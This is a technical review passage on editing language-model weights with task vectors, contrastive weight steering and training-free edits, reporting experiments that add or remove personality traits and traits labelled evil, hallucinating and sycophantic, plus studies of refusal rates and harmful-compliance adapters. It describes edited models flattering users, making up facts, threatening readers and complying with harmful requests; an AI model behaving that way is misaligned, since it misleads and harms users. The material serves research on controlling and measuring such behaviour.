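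### Deltas for personality traits

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, made task vectors for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 Instruct ten times, on 10,000 dialogues each time, to get one vector for the high end and one for the low end of each trait. They repeated the main experiments with Qwen 2.5 and saw similar patterns.

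To measure the traits, they interviewed each model with the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire designed for people. The model was told to imagine being a real person and answered in its own words, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 answers, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. Each model also wrote a 300-word self-introduction, and software counted the words in it that belonged to categories psychologists associate with each trait.

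Sun and colleagues added each single-trait delta with 20 coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0, and the coefficient's correlation with the questionnaire score was above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. The effect kept growing past λ = 1. With the low-agreeableness delta at λ = 1, the model wrote that it cared only about people who could help it reach its goals. At λ = 2, it called the reader a pawn and promised to throw them away. Scores on an instruction-following test stayed stable throughout.

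Subtraction worked much less well. The table gives questionnaire scores for the original model and for edits with λ = 1 and λ = −1:

| Trait | Original | High delta added | Low delta added | High delta subtracted | Low delta subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
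| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Subtracting a low-trait delta should raise the trait's score. Sun and colleagues write that it did, but their figures show that it lowered all five scores. They also noticed that the edited models had begun to answer with disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". All ten deltas come from dialogues in which the speaker has a personality, so they probably share a component for talking like a person. Subtracting any of them would remove that component, and a model that denies having feelings probably scores low on every trait. Consistent with this, the cosine similarities between the deltas were above 0.3, although some of the deltas represent opposite traits.

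The overlap may also explain why traits combined poorly. Sun and colleagues built all 32 combinations of high and low traits, adding five deltas at a time with coefficients from 0.1 to 0.4. The average correlation between the intended and measured intensity fell to 0.58, or 0.65 when they first deleted random entries of the deltas. Describing the five traits in the prompt instead gave a correlation of 0.83. The smaller coefficients may explain part of the fall, since a narrow range of intended values lowers a correlation by itself. Larger coefficients were not an option because the models became worse at following instructions once the five coefficients added up to more than 2.

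### Transfer to other fine-tuned models

Sun and colleagues then applied the deltas to other descendants of Llama 3.1 Instruct: models that play characters, Korean and Chinese models, and one that also takes images. They did not simply add the trait to the finished model. For the characters, the Korean model and the image model, they give the recipe as

θ_new = θ_base + 0.6·τ_model + 1.4·τ_trait

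where τ_model is everything the receiving model learned in its own fine-tuning. The edit therefore strengthens the trait and discards 40% of the recipient's own weight change.

This recipe raised the extraversion score of a model playing Beethoven from 2.4 to 3.9. The model had previously answered a question about being shy by describing a lonely childhood, but it now denied being shy and called itself a genius. The high-extraversion delta also worked across languages, although the training dialogues were in English. It raised the Korean model's score from 3.15 to 4.44 and the Chinese model's from 2.25 to 3.75.

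The low-extraversion delta hardly transferred. It lowered the score by 0.85 in the original model, but by only 0.15 in the Korean model and 0.12 in the Chinese model. Drops this small could come from scaling down the recipient's own fine-tuning alone. The Chinese model's score had little room to fall, but the Korean model started higher than the original Llama. An edit may therefore work in one direction but fail in the other after a transfer, which a test of only the high-trait deltas would have missed.

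### General behaviour or response style

A refusal rate is a fairly direct measure of safety, since the developer wants the model to decline harmful requests. Results on other topics and in Vietnamese also show that RESTA's effect extends beyond the wording of its 100 training pairs. But a model can sound safer without being safer, so *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) scores the safety of the content and the retention of refusals separately.

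Han and Takahashi give examples of how labels can fail to match the text. The judges labeled some responses as harmful compliance even though the responses opened with an apology and a refusal. In other cases, the label changed from compliance to refusal after the edit, but the opening of the response stayed nearly the same. Refusal rates also need harmless prompts as a control, since a model could refuse everything.

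A model that writes out its reasoning can give harmful help there and then refuse in its final answer, as Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They judge the reasoning and the answer separately and count a response as unsafe if either one is. To restore safety, they use further training instead of weight arithmetic, with a reward that penalises harm in both parts.

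The evidence that personality deltas change general behaviour is weaker. The questionnaire and the self-introduction both ask the model to describe itself, and the deltas come from dialogues written to display a trait, so a high score could mean the model has learned to play a character. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models' activations on the questionnaire closely resembled those of the original model when its prompt described a personality (cosine similarity above 0.9 at every layer).

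Their image experiment goes a little further, because the training dialogues contained no pictures. Edited models described photographs that people high or low in a trait had liked, and human judges usually rated the description from the model with the matching trait as more favourable. But the prompt asked how the scene made the model feel, which again invites it to perform a personality.

On school mathematics problems, the activations of the personality models barely differed from those of the original model. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the edit leaves reasoning intact, but it may equally mean that the trait disappears when the conversation is not about the model. A conscientious person would check their arithmetic more often, but these experiments tested for the trait only by asking the model about itself.

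## Contrastive weight differences and a side-by-side test on character traits

When Sun and colleagues subtracted a low-trait personality delta, the trait's score fell instead of rising, probably because all their deltas shared a component for talking like a person. One way to remove such a component is to fine-tune the same starting model twice, once to show a behaviour (θ₊) and once to show its opposite (θ₋), and use the difference θ₊ − θ₋, called a *contrastive delta*, as the edit. The subtraction cancels whatever both runs learned.

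### What a task vector contains besides the trait

Fine-tuning on narrow data leaves traces of the data's topic and format in a model's activations, even when the model reads unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of their originals on the first five tokens of random web text. They then steered the fine-tuned models with the average difference. A model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with fragments of a cake recipe. An AI agent that saw these differences and could send each model five prompts identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the differences.

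The constant difference probably arises because all the training examples have something in common, so the model can lower its loss by shifting toward that shared feature on every input. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference, the models predicted their training data worse, and two of the three models tested predicted general text better. These experiments measured activations, but the compared models differed only in their weights, so the task vector must contain the cause of the difference.

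Weight differences also contain general training effects. In *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning a chat model also reinforces its instruction-following, so adding several task vectors together adds this reinforcement several times. They gave less weight to the layers where a specialist model's total change from the base model most resembled the change from instruction tuning. When they merged three Gemma 2 specialists, this lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11.9 to 10.4 and slightly raised all three task scores.

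These extras do the most harm in subtraction. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, trained one LoRA adapter on ordinary instructions and another on false answers to the same instructions. A model needs fluent language to write a convincing false answer, so the second adapter also contained useful skills. Subtracting the whole second adapter from the first made the model's text repetitive once λ reached about 0.6. When asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster, the edited model chose the tortoise and then repeated itself at length.

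The repair works on each row of each weight matrix. It treats the direction halfway between the two adapters' rows as the shared skill, removes that part from the "false" row, and subtracts only the rest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice truthfulness test rose from 33.3% to 36.0%, compared with 33.5% for direct subtraction at its best coefficient. With an adapter trained on toxic text, the share of toxic responses fell from 12.5% to 6%, compared with 10% for direct subtraction.

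Damirchi and colleagues did something similar with the toxic task vector that had barely improved Llama 2 on ToxiGen when subtracted whole. They used seven other fine-tuned models to find the part of the vector those models shared, and subtracted only the rest. This lowered the ToxiGen score from 79.1 to 32.1, and performance on the control tasks dropped less than before. Both methods have to infer the shared part from models trained for other purposes, whereas a contrastive delta gets it from a second training run designed to match the first.

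### A two-component example

Suppose fine-tuning changes a model in only two ways that matter: the trait and the format of the training dialogues. Write each task vector as (trait, format):

τ₊ = (1.0, 2.0) and τ₋ = (−0.6, 1.8)

Both runs learned the format almost equally well, and they moved in opposite directions on the trait. The starting weights cancel, so

θ₊ − θ₋ = τ₊ − τ₋ = (1.6, 0.2)

To compare the edits fairly, scale each one to change the trait by the same amount:

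| Edit | Coefficient | Change in trait | Change in format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add τ₊ | 1 | +1 | +2 |
| Subtract τ₊ | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Add the contrastive delta | 0.625 | +1 | +0.125 |
| Subtract the contrastive delta | −0.625 | −1 | −0.125 |

The contrastive edit has a sixteenth of the side effect. This should matter most for subtraction, which moves the format component to values no training run has produced.

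But cancellation removes only what the two runs share, so if the "evil" dialogues were also longer than the "good" ones, the delta would include length. It can also remove too little when one run hardly changes the model. For example, fine-tuning a polite chat model on its own polite answers may leave θ₋ close to the starting weights, and the contrastive delta would then be close to the plain task vector.

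Random differences between the two runs do not cancel either. If each run adds an unrelated error of length 0.1, the difference between them has an error of about 0.14. That is small compared with a trait component of 1.6. But if the two models barely differed in the trait, with a component of 0.1, changing the trait by 1 would require a coefficient of 10, which would also scale the error up to 1.4.

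### Early tests on sentiment and style

Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and, separately, on negative ones. They then changed the sentiment of its text in two ways:

θ_new = ½(θ₊ + θ₋) + λ(θ₊ − θ₋)

θ_new = θ_pre + λ(θ₊ − θ₋)

Both versions add the same contrastive delta, but one starts from the midpoint of the two fine-tuned models and the other from the original GPT-2. The midpoint retains what the fine-tuned models learned about film reviews, which the original GPT-2 lacks. The two versions shifted sentiment by similar amounts, but only the text from the midpoint version drifted towards the style of film reviews, so the delta mainly encodes sentiment and contains little of the topic.

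The evidence for this drift is indirect. The midpoint models predicted film reviews better, and their text was less predictable to a larger GPT-2 with no extra training. Rofin and colleagues caution that this second measure gives better scores to text typical of GPT-2, so a better score does not mean better writing.

In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained pairs of LoRA models from Llama 2 for opposite extremes of simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. In some pairs, the two models were less orthogonal than unrelated models, as one would expect if they had learned something in common. Style changed smoothly along the line between the two models in each pair, and for about one delta beyond either end. Past that, perplexity rose sharply and the style scores became unpredictable.

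Their data also show how hard it is to find two sets of text that differ only in the intended trait. The "simple" model was trained on very simple stories and the "complex" one on chapters of novels, which probably differ in subject and vocabulary as well as complexity. Answers that one model gives to the same questions under opposite instructions match much more closely.

### How Perin and colleagues compared the edits

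Perin and colleagues generated data of this kind for three traits: evil, hallucinating (making up facts) and sycophantic (flattering the user). They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model answered 20 questions under five system prompts that called for the trait and five that called for its opposite, ten times each. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, filtered out answers that were incoherent or did not follow the instruction.

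They made a plain task vector by fine-tuning on answers that showed the trait. For contrastive weight steering (CWS), a method they credit to Fierro and Roger (2025), they also fine-tuned a model on the opposite answers and multiplied the difference between the two models' weights by a number k. The other three methods needed no fine-tuning: ordinary activation steering, a new edit of their own, and *Steer2Edit* (2026), which turns steering vectors into small weight edits.

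To test addition, they asked each edited model 20 questions, ten times each, without telling it to show the trait. The subtraction test was harder because the edit had to counteract system prompts that told the model to show a trait, such as evil. The judge scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The control tasks were MMLU (a general knowledge exam) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

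For each method they tuned, they chose the addition setting with the highest trait score among those with coherence of at least 70, then reused it for subtraction with the sign reversed. This avoids a second round of tuning, but a coefficient that works well for addition may be far too large for subtraction. The rule also excludes MMLU and GSM8K scores, so it can select an edit that ruins the model's arithmetic as long as its answers to the trait questions remain readable.

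*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of activation steering, uses a stricter rule. It chooses the setting that changes behaviour most while keeping losses on a set of protected abilities within a limit, then tests that setting on held-out behaviour and ability data without allowing another choice. Perin and colleagues don't describe a separate set of questions for tuning, so their addition scores may be somewhat optimistic.

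### Plain task vectors against CWS

For addition, neither method was clearly better. Before any edit, Llama solved 77.10% of the GSM8K problems and Qwen 78.54%.

| Model and trait | Trait, unedited | Trait, task vector added | Trait, CWS added | GSM8K, task vector | GSM8K, CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.00 | 95.62 | 90.67 | 59.97 | 74.45 |
| Llama, hallucinating | 17.03 | 94.54 | 99.09 | 76.42 | 36.09 |
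| Llama, sycophantic | 3.60 | 89.55 | 87.13 | 75.97 | 77.41 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.00 | 74.45 | 65.64 | 74.30 | 76.72 |
| Qwen, hallucinating | 11.46 | 73.98 | 99.96 | 79.53 | 63.76 |
| Qwen, sycophantic | 4.35 | 60.13 | 91.02 | 78.17 | 63.84 |

Each method had the higher trait score in three of the six settings. Both could also lower Llama's mathematics score, which fell by 17 points with the evil task vector and by 41 with the CWS hallucination edit.

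For subtraction, CWS suppressed the trait more in all six settings. The "unedited" column here shows the model under prompts that demand the trait:

| Model and trait | Trait, unedited | Trait, task vector subtracted | Trait, CWS subtracted | GSM8K, task vector | GSM8K, CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.42 | 8.59 | 1.64 | 75.89 | 77.18 |
| Llama, hallucinating | 97.53 | 26.02 | 3.26 | 75.59 | 0.30 |
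| Llama, sycophantic | 92.06 | 32.29 | 24.91 | 76.72 | 77.63 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.85 | 24.46 | 0.00 | 79.68 | 15.69 |
| Qwen, hallucinating | 79.94 | 33.66 | 0.00 | 76.72 | 74.60 |
| Qwen, sycophantic | 64.72 | 10.48 | 5.79 | 79.76 | 80.43 |

The advantage appears in subtraction, as the two-component example predicts. But two of the six CWS edits nearly destroyed the model's ability to do math. After the hallucination edit, Llama solved only about three GSM8K problems in a thousand. Its MMLU score fell only from 68.26 to 64.21, so a test that used MMLU as the only control would have missed the severity of the damage.

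The coherence score was not a reliable warning either. It fell to 65 for Llama's hallucination edit, below the minimum of 70 that the same setting had met under addition. But Qwen scored 87 for coherence after the evil edit, even though that edit left it with 15.69% on GSM8K. Perin and colleagues don't explain these failures. The size of k can't fully explain them, because Qwen kept nearly all of its mathematical ability after the hallucination edit, which had the largest k.

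Subtracting the plain task vectors did much less damage, lowering GSM8K scores by at most two points. But it suppressed the traits less evenly than the averages suggest. Qwen's evil score averaged 24.46, with a standard deviation of 34 across prompts. Perin and colleagues note that middling averages often arise because some prompts reliably bring out the trait while others hardly do, so a user who finds the right prompt might still get a very evil answer.

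It is tempting to credit the contrast for the stronger suppression, but the two methods differed in other ways too:

- The task vectors came from five full passes through the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The CWS models trained for at most 100 steps at a fifth of that rate, with early stopping.
- For CWS, the researchers tried 11 values of k from 1 to 20 and selected 4 or 6 for Llama and 10 to 18 for Qwen. They list no such search for the task vectors, which suggests that they used a coefficient of 1. Adding the task vector would then simply give back the fine-tuned model.

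CWS may therefore suppress traits more partly because its edits were stronger, and break the model more often for the same reason. Shorter training produces a smaller delta, which needs a larger multiplier, and the multiplier also enlarges any random differences between the two runs. Isolating the effect of the contrast would require training both kinds of delta the same way and searching the same range of edit sizes for each.

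### A weight edit without fine-tuning

Perin and colleagues propose the *Training-Free Task Vector* (TFTV), a weight edit based on a contrast between activations. The method starts with a steering vector s, the difference in average activations between the two sets of answers, and turns it into a change to a weight matrix W whose output feeds into those activations.

First, divide s by its length to get s̄. Next, record μ, the average input that W receives on the same data. Then split W by singular value decomposition:

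W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each term measures how much of the input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by σᵢ, and writes the result along the direction uᵢ. TFTV keeps the input directions and their strengths, but makes all of them write along s̄:

TFTV = s̄qᵀ, where q = Σᵢ sign(μᵀvᵢ) σᵢvᵢ

W_new = W + α · TFTV

The coefficient α serves the same purpose as λ. The sign in q ensures that each input direction pushes the average input towards the trait. Since the edit is one column times one row, it has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

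For example, let W be a 2 × 2 matrix with strengths σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 1 along the input directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let μ = (2, −1). Then q = (3, −1). For the average input, the edit adds 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 7 units of s̄ to the output, before scaling by α. For the input (0, 1), it adds −1 unit, which moves the output slightly away from the trait.

Perin and colleagues prove three properties:

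- *Norm matching.* The edit has the same overall size as W (both √10 in the example), so α = 0.04 changes the matrix by 4% of its size in any layer.
- *Steering.* For the average input, the change in output is c·s̄, where c = Σᵢ σᵢ|μᵀvᵢ| is never negative.
- *Linearity.* Adding the edits for two steering vectors gives the same result as adding the steering vectors and then building one edit.

Linearity holds exactly only if the two edits use the same μ. In the experiments, each trait had its own μ, so linearity held only approximately. None of the three properties covers what the rest of the network does with the changed output, so the effect on behaviour has to be tested.

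The researchers edited one attention matrix per layer, mostly in the middle layers, with α between 0.03 and 0.05. The table compares the trait scores with those of the other two methods that need no fine-tuning:

| Model and trait | Steering added | Steer2Edit added | TFTV added | Steering subtracted | Steer2Edit subtracted | TFTV subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 14.06 | 26.69 | 63.26 | 58.67 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
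| Llama, hallucinating | 61.51 | 89.25 | 98.55 | 79.13 | 5.31 | 1.85 |
| Llama, sycophantic | 63.86 | 81.44 | 94.64 | 53.65 | 5.31 | 14.62 |
| Qwen, evil | 8.58 | 5.04 | 61.96 | 12.77 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, hallucinating | 88.96 | 94.23 | 99.80 | 38.61 | 34.31 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, sycophantic | 90.46 | 50.39 | 89.78 | 10.88 | 3.69 | 3.14 |

TFTV was the best of the three methods at adding a trait in five of the six settings. The exception was making Llama evil, where it scored 63.26, against 95.62 and 90.67 for the two fine-tuned methods, the task vector and CWS. At subtracting a trait, TFTV beat the plain task vector in every setting and either beat CWS or came within a fraction of a point of it.

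TFTV stands out most for how little it harms other abilities. Across all 12 edits, GSM8K fell by at most 5.9 points and MMLU by at most 2.1. *Steer2Edit* lowered Llama's MMLU score by four to six points in every setting. Subtracting its hallucination edit left Qwen's coherence near zero. The incoherent model still got a hallucination score of 34.31, so the trait score alone is not very informative when a model is broken.

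Adding TFTVs for the same three traits also worked on a small Gemma 4 model and a 14-billion-weight Ministral model, giving trait scores from 69 to 96. Adding a TFTV for humour raised Llama's score from 0.05 to 79.16 and Qwen's from zero to 88.39.

All these scores come from one judge and one style of question. On existing tests with other formats, the edits moved results in the expected direction in 11 of 12 cases for Llama and 10 of 12 for Qwen, though often only slightly. The evil edit that raised Llama's trait score from 0 to 63 lowered its score on a test of moral judgement only from 50.06 to 45.70. The largest changes were on a test of common misconceptions, where the hallucination edit cut Qwen's accuracy from 47.98% to 28.27%. So the edits also affect how the models answer other kinds of questions, but by much less than one might expect from the judge's scores.

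The group that invented the method also ran all the competing ones. It gave *Steer2Edit* a much wider search than its own edit, with 125 candidate settings per trait. Even so, the ranking of the five methods isn't settled, because it comes from a single group that used one judge and a selection rule that ignores the control tasks.

### Subtracting three traits at once

The researchers also added up the edits for all three traits and subtracted the sum. In the table for Llama, each pair of trait scores shows the single edit for that trait and then the combined edit:

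| Method | Evil | Hallucinating | Sycophantic | MMLU, combined | GSM8K, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 58.67 → 17.05 | 79.13 → 56.22 | 53.65 → 28.34 | 67.04 | 55.04 |
| Steer2Edit | 0.13 → 0.51 | 5.31 → 12.46 | 5.31 → 2.11 | 39.32 | 32.30 |
| TFTV | 0.49 → 0.03 | 1.85 → 1.54 | 14.62 → 1.94 | 68.36 | 79.15 |
| Task vectors | 8.59 → 0.25 | 26.02 → 44.71 | 32.29 → 6.16 | 59.62 | 32.90 |
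| CWS | 1.64 → 0.00 | 3.26 → 5.55 | 24.91 → 5.50 | 61.39 | 1.52 |

Combining all three plain task vectors suppressed evil and sycophancy better than the single edits had, but made hallucination worse. It also cut the GSM8K score to 32.90, although no single edit had taken it below 75. The hallucination score had stayed between 24 and 28 when the researchers combined the hallucination edit with just one other, so hallucination got worse only when they added the third.

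In the two-component example, three task vectors for different traits would each move their own trait by 1, while their shared format component would add up to 6. This would explain the large drop in Llama's general abilities. It does not explain the results for Qwen, where the combined task vectors suppressed all three traits better than the single ones did and still left the GSM8K score at 74.00. However, the coherence of Qwen's answers to the prompts demanding evil fell from 93 to 43.

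CWS, which should cancel the shared part, kept Llama's GSM8K score at 76.88 when the researchers combined only the evil and sycophancy edits. Every combination that included the hallucination edit brought the score below 2, as did that edit alone. In Qwen, the edits interacted less predictably. The evil edit alone cut GSM8K to 15.69, but with the other two edits added, the score was 60.50. Adding the evil edit to the sycophancy edit raised sycophancy from 5.79 to 30.08.

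TFTV's edits combined best, apparently because they reinforce one another. Subtracting only the hallucination edit also lowered Llama's evil score from 95.42 to 26.22 and its sycophancy score from 92.06 to 50.57, and it lowered Qwen's evil score to 0.02. This overlap helps suppress all three traits, but it also means that the hallucination edit is not specific to hallucination. The overlap may arise because all three contrasts compare answers under prompts that demand bad behaviour with answers under prompts that forbid it, so part of each edit may just make the model less willing to obey a bad instruction.

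Even the best combination had side effects. It cut Llama's sycophancy score from 14.62 to 1.94, but the coherence of those answers fell from 90 to 61, too low to pass the rule used to choose the single edits. In Qwen, coherence held up, but the GSM8K score fell to 69.60, nine points below that of the unedited model.

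## What averaging many weight differences does to the edit

Perin and colleagues added edits for three different traits, whereas a global centroid edit usually averages many weight differences for one behaviour. Averaging keeps what the weight differences have in common and shrinks the rest, so it helps when the common part is the behaviour the editor wants and can fail badly when it isn't.

### Length and angle

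Take k deltas, each of length r, and suppose every pair has the same cosine similarity, ρ. The squared length of their sum contains k products of a delta with itself, each worth r², and k(k − 1) products of two different deltas, each worth ρr²:

‖τ₁ + … + τ_k‖² = k r² + k(k − 1) ρ r²

Dividing the sum by k divides its squared length by k², so the average τ̄ has length

‖τ̄‖ = r √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

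The dot product of the average with any one delta, τ_i, is r²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k. Dividing this by the two lengths gives the cosine between them:

cos(τ̄, τ_i) = √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

The same square root appears in both results, so an average half as long as the original deltas is also at 60° to each of them.

| Number of deltas | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71r, 45° | 0.74r, 42° | 0.87r, 30° | 0.97r, 13° |
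| 8 | 0.35r, 69° | 0.46r, 63° | 0.75r, 41° | 0.96r, 17° |
| 100 | 0.10r, 84° | 0.33r, 71° | 0.71r, 45° | 0.95r, 18° |

As k grows, the square root approaches √ρ. The average of unrelated deltas (ρ = 0) therefore shrinks towards zero, while the average of deltas with ρ = 0.5 never gets shorter than about 0.71r.

An average can be shorter than the individual deltas without being a worse edit, because averaging can shrink the parts they don't share. Suppose each delta has length r, any two have cosine similarity ρ, and each is the sum of a part common to all of them and a private part orthogonal to everything else. The shared part has length r√ρ, and averaging leaves it unchanged. Each private part has length r√(1 − ρ), and averaging k of them divides that length by √k. With eight deltas and ρ = 0.5, a single delta is 45° away from the shared part, while the average is 19° away.

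The part that the deltas share may not be the wanted behaviour. For example, Sun and colleagues' ten personality deltas had pairwise cosines above 0.3, and they probably shared a tendency to talk like a person. If every cosine were exactly 0.3, the average of all ten would have a cosine of 0.90 with the shared part, so it would consist mostly of this side effect and lose most of the personality. Subtracting the average of one group from the average of its opposite avoids this by cancelling what the two groups share, as a contrastive delta does.

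### What a larger coefficient can and can't repair

Raising λ can restore the length of a short average, but it doesn't change the average's angle to each delta. For eight unrelated deltas, λ = 2.83 brings the edit back to length r, but it still moves the model only 0.35r along any one delta.

Setting λ = 8 moves the weights the full distance r along each delta. The full edit then has length 2.83r, and for any one delta, the other seven move the weights 2.65r perpendicular to it. If the loss on a control task curves equally in all directions, the full edit raises that loss about eight times as much as a single delta does.

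Multiplying the average of eight deltas by λ = 8 gives their sum, so Ilharco and colleagues' successful eight-task CLIP model was a rescaled centroid edit. Most pairs of its task vectors were close to orthogonal, but weight disentanglement limited their interference with one another's tasks. Predicting whether an edit will fail therefore requires knowing what the sideways movement does to the model, as well as the angle.

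Rescaling was less successful in *Stay Unique, Stay Efficient* (2025), which merged eight fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa, one for each task. The separate models had an average score of 85.56. Averaging their weights lowered this to 51.34, and task arithmetic, which rescales the same average, raised it only to 66.65. The recovery was uneven. One task's score rose from 64.11 to 85.89, close to its own model's 94.04, while another's rose from 13.96 to 18.78, far below its own model's 60.18. A single coefficient scales the edit for all eight tasks, so an editor can't raise it for the second task without also affecting the first.

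### Opposite deltas cancel

So far we have assumed that every pair of deltas has the same cosine. If the cosines vary but the deltas have equal lengths, the formula for the average's length still holds, with ρ as the mean cosine over all pairs. But the angle between the average and each delta can then vary a great deal from one delta to another.

In the extreme case, half of the deltas equal +u and the other half −u, so their average is zero and remains zero under any coefficient. If six of eight deltas equal +u and two equal −u, the average is 0.5u. Setting λ = 2 then applies +u, which matches the six deltas in full but is the opposite of the other two.

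This could happen with any behaviour whose correction depends on the topic. Suppose a chat model is overconfident about history and too hesitant about medicine. Fine-tuning it on well-judged history answers would make it express more doubt, and doing the same with medical answers would make it express less. Both deltas improve the match between confidence and accuracy, but their average might do little for either topic.

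*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) offers some evidence that apparently similar edits can form distinct groups. Paul trained LoRA adapters for a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model on pairs of responses with the preference reversed, so that one group learned to prefer the more harmful response and the other the less helpful one. All other training settings were the same.

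The direction in which these adapters' weight differences varied most separated the two groups perfectly, and it had almost no relation to the length of training. On a set of harmful requests, the first group complied 26.6% of the time and the second 15.3%, compared with 11.2% for ordinary adapters. If an editor combined both groups into a single "bad assistant" group, averaging their weight differences would weaken whatever separates them.

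This doesn't prove that the deltas cancel. Paul found the direction with principal component analysis, which subtracts the overall mean before measuring variation. Any two distinct groups will then lie on opposite sides of zero, even if their original deltas point in broadly similar directions.

Unequal lengths cause a milder version of the same problem. If two orthogonal deltas have lengths 1 and 3, their average has a cosine of 0.95 with the longer one and 0.32 with the shorter. In Paul's preliminary tests, adapters trained for more steps always had longer weight differences, so a plain average would favour the longest runs. Scaling every delta to the same length before averaging removes this bias, but also gives a run that learned almost nothing as much influence as the others.

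### Few models and millions of weights

Random differences between training runs can swamp the difference between two group averages, because a little noise in each of millions of weights adds up to a long vector.

Suppose each delta has 10 million weights, and training noise changes each weight by about 10⁻⁴. The noise in a single model then has length 10⁻⁴ × √10⁷, or about 0.32. Now average 10 models that show a behaviour and 10 that show its opposite, and suppose the true difference between the groups has length 0.1. Subtracting one average from the other leaves noise of length

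10⁻⁴ × √(10⁷ × 2/10) ≈ 0.14

The noise is longer than the signal. The cosine between the estimated difference and the true one is

0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.58

which is an angle of about 55°. With only one model per group, the cosine would be 0.22. Reaching 0.9 would take 86 models per group, far more than most editors are likely to train.

An editor can estimate the noise without running the model. They split each group in half at random, compute the difference between group averages separately from each half, and measure the cosine between the two results. In this example it would be about 0.2, which clearly indicates noise. The check doesn't catch unintended differences shared by a whole group. If all the models in one group learned to write longer answers, that difference would appear in both halves, and the cosine would be high.

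An edit can still work when its cosine with the true direction is low. Adding a random vector had no measurable effect on GPT-2 Large, and Tang and colleagues found that Llama 3 could tolerate random noise longer than the delta. If the extra length is random, the editor can raise λ until the useful component is large enough and may do little harm. But training runs on different datasets also differ in topic, format and style. The calculation counts these differences as noise, though they affect the model's output.

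### Averaging the factors of LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter changes the model only through the product of its two matrices, B and A. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately usually gives a different edit from averaging the products.

In the smallest example, each matrix is a single number. One adapter has B = 1 and A = 1, and another has B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, so the adapters make the same edit, and the average of the products is also 1. But averaging the Bs and As separately gives 0 for each, so the merged adapter does nothing.

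For two adapters in general, averaging the factors gives

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The correct average of the two updates is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Averaging the A and B factors separately gives each update half that weight and adds two cross terms that neither training run produced. With k adapters, each update gets a weight of 1/k² instead of 1/k.

The mismatch arises because many pairs of factors have the same product. For any invertible matrix M, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves the edit unchanged but can greatly change both stored matrices. If all the adapters have the same A, averaging their Bs gives the exact average of the edits.

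In other cases, the editor should multiply each adapter's B and A matrices first and then average the products. The average of k adapters can have a rank up to k times that of one adapter, but it still fits the LoRA format. To write it in that format, the editor places the B matrices side by side, stacks the A matrices on top of each other, and divides one of the two combined matrices by k.

### Where averaging improves a model

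The best-known success of weight averaging is *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which fine-tuned the same CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times with randomly chosen settings for learning rate, training length and other options. The researchers then averaged weights from these models, instead of following the usual practice of keeping only the most accurate one. They also tested the results on five image sets that differ from ImageNet in style or difficulty.

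| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted image sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Average of all 72 models | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble (averaged outputs) | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The greedy soup starts with the most accurate model on held-out data. It then goes down the ranking and adds each model only if held-out accuracy does not fall. It kept 5 of the 72 models.

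The plain average of all the models is most like a global centroid edit, and on ImageNet it did slightly worse than the best single model. Wortsman and colleagues saw the plain average do better only when every individual model was accurate. High learning rates can put a region of high error between two models, and the average may fall in that region. The gains were small in their preliminary tests on text classification. For BERT, the greedy soup scored 0 to 0.7 points higher than the best of 32 models on four tasks.

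Averaging two of the CLIP models helped more when their deltas were closer to a right angle, even though those pairs have the shortest averages. Both models had learned the same task, so much of the difference between them was probably error, and removing it improved the model.

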